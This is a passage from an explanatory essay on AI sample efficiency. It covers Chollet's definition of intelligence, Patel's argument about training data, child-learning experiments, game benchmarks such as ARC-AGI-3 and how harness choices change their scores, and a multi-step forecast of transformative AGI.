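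The remaining weaknesses include several skills that children acquire early, such as seeing how shapes relate to each other and remembering recent events. Hendrycks and colleagues also left out movement and touch, which children start to develop before they can talk and which, according to Moravec's paradox, would be hard for machines. But five-year-olds still make up facts, and adults have much better working memory than children. So the age at which children acquire a skill doesn't reliably predict whether models still lack it.

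GPT-4's excellent English did not by itself enable it to hear. Developers had to train later models on sound, and they trained them on images to improve their vision. Learning language may have helped more with reasoning, although later training improved that too. A model's strengths may therefore be of little use in predicting how soon its next weakness will disappear.

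## Can models learn new skills as people do?

A model with gaps in its abilities could still have general intelligence if it could fill those gaps when needed. People do this throughout their working lives. A nurse who moves to another hospital has to learn a new records system, new drug protocols and the habits of dozens of colleagues. She usually learns them in a few months, without anyone preparing thousands of examples for her.

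### Measuring how well something learns

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the rate at which a learner turns its experience and prior knowledge into new skills at worthwhile tasks that involve some uncertainty. Chollet objected to judging machines by skill alone, because developers can give them as much skill as they like through built-in knowledge or unlimited training data.

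In simplified form, each task contributes this much to a learner's intelligence:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test differs from the practice. It is zero if the simplest method that worked during practice also works in the test. Priors are the useful knowledge the learner starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it gets from practice. The full definition averages over many tasks and gives more weight to the valuable ones.

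Suppose Ana and Ben learn an unfamiliar card game, and both end up choosing the right card 90 per cent of the time in situations they haven't practised. Ana needs 10 hands to get there and Ben needs 100. If we set the generalisation difficulty at 0.5 and measure prior knowledge in hands of practice, their results are:

| Learner | Priors | Experience | Skill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.030 |
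| Ben | 5 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.004 |
| Ana, if she already knew a very similar game | 95 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.004 |

Ana is seven times as efficient as Ben if they start with the same knowledge. If she already knew a similar game, we learn much less about her from her quick progress, and she is no more efficient than Ben.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real child or model, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest computer program that would do the job, and there is no general method for finding that program. Oddly, his definition would also give a very low score to a machine that could do every human job on its first day, since it would have nothing left to learn. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. Chollet doesn't claim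 that his definition is the only correct one. His formula is still a good guide for researchers, who should report how much a model already knew and how much it practised as well as its final score.

### The practice behind a model's skills

Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that models have improved mainly because developers have given them more and better data, and may not have become much better at learning from it. According to Patel, each skill requires at least hundreds of human experts to write example answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. Companies that supply this material advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files or draft realistic securities filings. In reinforcement learning, a model may then attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times so that the training program can reward the best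 attempts, whereas a student might try a textbook problem once or twice.

He also gives examples from outside language. Most people can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, but robots still can't do complex, open-ended work after training on millions of hours of demonstrations. A teenager learns to drive with at least a thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed, even counting all the physical experience of the teenager's first sixteen years.

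These figures show how much data companies use, which may be more than a model needs. A company that sells a product for lawyers will keep paying for examples as long as the new ones reduce errors, even if the model learned the basics from the first few. The companies also don't publish their data, so outsiders can't check how many experts helped teach each skill.

One common reply is that larger models learn from less data, so developers could close the gap by building models as large as the brain. Patel answers with the scaling law from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study, which extends the law that Frank used for his small models:

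*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β.

The new middle term is the penalty for limited size, where *N* is the number of weights. The last term is still the penalty for limited data. The most economical use of computing power makes α times the size penalty equal to β times the data penalty. An infinitely large model would have no size penalty, so it could afford a larger data penalty and still reach the same *L*. The data it needed would shrink by a factor of

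(1 + β ÷ α)^(1/β).

With the study's values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, this is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10.

Developers now often train models on more text than the economical rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Enlarging such a model would save more data than enlarging one that follows the rule. If its size penalty were three times its data penalty, making it infinitely large would cut the data it needed by a factor of about 140. That is still far less than the data gap for language, which is at least in the thousands. But the law describes pretraining, so we can't use it to predict how many examples a very large model would need to learn bookkeeping afterwards.

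Another reply is that people learn from everything they see and hear, as well as from words. Patel accepts that counting this input would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, but he points out that blind and deaf people have general intelligence without much of it. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that over 99 per cent of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, but warns that the calculation is controversial. If the estimate is roughly right, people born blind develop general intelligence with less than a hundredth of the usual sensory data.

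### Learning by watching and by doing

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) think that models lack the means to manage their own learning. They distinguish learning by observation, which they call System A, from learning by action, which they call System B. A baby uses System A to learn which speech sounds matter in its language. It relies more on System B to learn to walk, rolling, crawling and wobbling until something works rather than starting by copying how adults move. Pretraining is a form of System A, and reinforcement learning is a form of System B.

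Observation and trial and error can each reduce the other's weaknesses. A learner that only observes can't easily tell causes from coincidences. If a lamp comes on whenever a father walks to the wall, his daughter may not know whether he or the switch is responsible until she presses the switch herself. But trial and error is slow when there are many things to try, and observation can narrow them down.

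A learner also needs something to decide when to watch, when to act and what to pay attention to, which Dupoux and colleagues call System M. Children make these decisions themselves, while engineers make them for a model by choosing its data, its rewards and the order of its training. Dupoux and colleagues say that a model learns "essentially nothing" after its release. They propose an outer process, inspired by evolution, that would shape System M and the learner's starting state, but they have not yet built such a learner.

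*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), by Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and the psychologist Alison Gopnik, draws a similar contrast between imitation and exploration. It compares language models to writing, printing and libraries, which pass on what people have already discovered. It argues that children also find out new things for themselves by acting on the world.

In one test, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. Most people associate a ruler with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Across a set of such problems, children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85 per cent of the time, and adults about 96 per cent. GPT-4 chose it about 76 per cent of the time, and other models did worse. GPT-4 was fairly close to the children, and current models would probably do better than GPT-4.

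Gopnik's best-known experiments use a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks, called "blickets", on it. In a 2004 study by David Sobel, Josh Tenenbaum and Gopnik, children saw two blocks set off the machine together, then saw one of them set it off alone. The second block might still have been a blicket, but the first was enough to explain what the children had seen. Three-year-olds called the second block a blicket about half the time, and four-year-olds only about 13 per cent of the time. After a couple of demonstrations, the four-year-olds had apparently worked out that the first block was a sufficient explanation.

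Older people don't always do better. In a later version, the machine worked only when two blickets were on it together, an unusual rule. Christopher Lucas and his colleagues reported in 2014 that four- and five-year-olds learned this rule from the evidence more readily than adults did. In 2017, Gopnik and colleagues tested a wider range of ages and found that preschoolers did better than school-age children, who did better than adolescents and adults. The adults tended to stick with the familiar idea that each blicket works by itself, even when it fitted the evidence less well.

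In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) gave language models a text version of the problem and let them choose which objects to try. The models usually discovered the ordinary rule but had trouble with the unusual one, much as adults do. The researchers suggest that the models may have picked up this bias from adults' writing. This supports Gopnik's view that models inherit our habits of thought, but adults with the same bias still have general intelligence and learn new jobs. Childlike exploration may help people make discoveries, but it may not be necessary for ordinary work.

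### Games that a model has not seen

Video games are a convenient way to compare learning speeds, because researchers can count every minute of practice. In 2015 DeepMind described DQN, a program that learned to play 49 Atari games, many of them at least as well as a professional tester. It practised each game for about 38 days of playing time, while the tester had about two hours. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero scored above the human reference level on more than half of 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, about as much practice as the tester had.

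EfficientZero shows that a neural network can sometimes learn from as little practice as a person, at least in hours of play. But it started from scratch on each game and learned nothing it could use elsewhere. The human players already had decades of experience with moving objects.

Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, has long worked on tests that use games neither the program nor its developers have seen. In 2018 he and his colleagues reported that networks trained on a single level of a game usually fail on other levels. Training on many computer-generated levels helped in some games. More recently, his group tested language models with the benchmark GVGAI-LLM (2025), which uses arcade-style games drawn with keyboard characters. Researchers can write new games for it quickly, so it is hard for developers to prepare their models for the test. The models kept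 making mistakes about where things were and failed at basic planning.

Newer models have done much better on a similar challenge. The ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) in March to test whether a system could learn games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few actions available, but has to work out what the actions do and how to win. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier.

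The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a model finishes a level in *a* actions and the human baseline is *h*, it gets

min(1.15, *h* ÷ *a*)²

for that level. A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and a model can't get full marks for a game without finishing it.

At launch, the best model scored 0.50 per cent, while people could solve every game, in the sense that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each one completed it on their first attempt. Most individuals would not get full marks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones the Foundation uses for official scores.

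In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another on the same private games. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

| Player | Games | What the player keeps between moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | Private | Its visible replies | 0.50% |
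| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Public | Its visible replies and recent moves | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Public | Its hidden reasoning, with summaries of older material | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Private | Notes that it chooses to keep | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Private | Its hidden reasoning, with summaries of older material | 99.9% |
| Average person, estimated by OpenAI | Public | Their own memory | 48% |

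Models like Astra reason in hidden text before each move. OpenAI explains that the official harness used in July deleted this text after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from its record of moves and brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A person playing this way would forget every thought they hadn't written down. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised it when space ran out.

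The higher score is therefore a better guide to how Astra learns in normal use, and it was achieved under conditions closer to those that people played under. The lower one is better for comparing companies' models, because every model gets the same simple, standard harness. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with that harness. According to Live Science, many researchers have emphasised that rival developers can't use the harness behind the 99.9 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. The rise on the standard harness, from less than 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent in under six months, is impressive in itself.

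With the better memory, Astra also needed less practice than people. At its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, compared with roughly $13 to pay a human tester.

In Chollet's terms, Astra needed very little experience within each game, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how large its priors were. A developer can generate millions of practice puzzles, and the Foundation suspects that companies did so, deliberately or not, for its earlier benchmarks. When the Foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle written in numbers, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number, although the prompt didn't mention colours. The new benchmark's private games differ from its public ones, so Astra can't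 have memorised the answers from the public games. It may still have had far more practice at working out strange games than any person.

The games are also short, and people who solved one typically took about eight minutes. Because the rules never change and there is a definite way to win, ARC Prize says that its result doesn't make Astra an AGI.

### Learning a job over several months

The methods that let Astra remember a game are forms of in-context learning, since its weights don't change while it plays. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), a discussion of Patel's essay, one commenter argued that we should compare human learning with in-context learning. A model can start using a new programming language after reading a few examples in its prompt.

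Google reported in 2024 that it had given Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and his colleagues later found that most of the benefit came from the example sentences and very little from the explanations of grammar. Still, the model learned something useful from a few hundred pages, which is much closer to human-level learning than pretraining is.

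A job lasts much longer than a translation exercise. Patel estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, an office worker takes in about 320,000 words in a month of 160 working hours, or about 416,000 tokens at 1.3 tokens a word. A model that could hold a million tokens in its prompt would run out of space in the third month. It would then have to summarise what it had learned or store it in files and look it up.

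Notes work well for some of what a new employee has to learn. A model can record that one client wants invoices by Thursday and that another never answers the phone. It is harder to write down how to tell when a client is unhappy, or which of fifty small faults in a machine is worth stopping production for. In a 2025 essay on why he didn't expect AGI soon, Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student play once, sending them away after a mistake and giving written instructions to the next student. Even excellent instructions wouldn't be enough to teach someone to play. The comparison slightly understates what models can do, since they often start with the equivalent of knowing how to play, but it shows why better notes may not be enough.

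Retraining can change the weights, and it has a great advantage over teaching people because every copy of the model gets the new skill at once. If it costs $10 million to teach a model to prepare a common kind of tax return, and the model prepares 10 million of them, the training costs a dollar per return. Patel makes the same argument against his own side, that inefficient training can be very profitable when companies spread its cost over billions of uses. But if only one factory needs a skill, and uses it 200 times a year, the same training would cost $50,000 per use in the first year. The factory would do better to train a person, unless the model could learn from a few months of ordinary work.

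Some companies already retrain deployed models on data from their use. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, said it was updating the model behind its code suggestions several times a day, using data on which suggestions programmers accepted. But this model learned from a huge number of users doing similar things, and Cursor's engineers had chosen what to reward. A company's only specialist in an unusual machine can't supply that much data.

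Patel argues that comparing pretraining to evolution can't explain why models need so many expert examples to learn later skills. An educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred teachers, and a model should be able to do the same if pretraining has given it what evolution gave us. His argument is persuasive only if models need all those examples to reach an ordinary standard, and the Kalamang result suggests that they sometimes need far fewer.

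A model may also have less to learn than a person. Much of the work of software engineers, analysts and accountants consists of common tasks, which developers can train models to do in advance. A new accountant spends years learning tax rules that a model already knows. If wide knowledge covers 95 per cent of a job, slow learning affects only the other 5 per cent. That share matters more in some jobs than in others. An accountant may still be useful without learning how her firm handles its most difficult client, but a manager who can't learn from last month's mistakes will soon stop being useful. Patel expects more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026, partly because they keep facing unfamiliar problems.

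The benchmarks described so far can't settle this question, because they mostly give a model a new task and stop when it finishes. A better test would put models and new employees in the same job for six months, with the same documents, colleagues and feedback, and compare how much each improved between the first month and the sixth. It would need to measure improvement separately from the starting level, since a model might be better than the employees on the first day and worse by the end.

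### Learning speed in forecasts

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders made learning speed a separate step in their 2023 essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely*. By transformative AGI they meant AI that could do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labour. They listed ten things that would have to happen, estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the estimates:

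| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of a person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| They greatly expand the supply of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
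| Wars don't prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't prevent it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The second step is about how long learning takes. People need twenty years or more to grow up and train as doctors or engineers. If researchers invented an AGI in the 2030s that learned from experience at a child's pace, it would still be at a schoolchild's level in 2043.

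However, a machine can learn in fewer years than a child even if it needs many more examples. Language models already do this, because developers can pretrain one in months by having many chips process the text at once. Similarly, a thousand robots could practise in separate kitchens and pool what they learned. AGI therefore doesn't have to match a child's sample efficiency to pass the second step, as long as it can get its experience in parallel.

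Parallel practice helps less when each result takes a long time. A thousand copies of a model could try a thousand treatment plans, but they would still wait six months to see how the patients were doing. Experience can also be scarce because few people do the job or because companies keep their records private. Efficient learning matters most for these kinds of work, which are common enough in medicine, management and research that a definition of general intelligence covering nearly all valuable work has to include them.

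If we were certain of the second step, that AGI would learn faster than people, the forecast would rise only from 0.4 to 1 per cent, with the other nine probabilities unchanged. A common objection to such forecasts is that one success makes others more likely, and that people underestimate this effect when they assign probabilities to a long list of steps. For example, an AGI that learned quickly might help engineers make computing cheaper. If that raised the probability of the third step from 16 to 50 per cent, the forecast would rise to about 3 per cent.

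According to Patel, the leading AI companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency. This could work if AI research consists mostly of tasks that suit current models, with quick experiments and results that a computer can check. If it also depends on judgement that researchers build up over years of failed projects, the models may need to learn more efficiently before they can do it.
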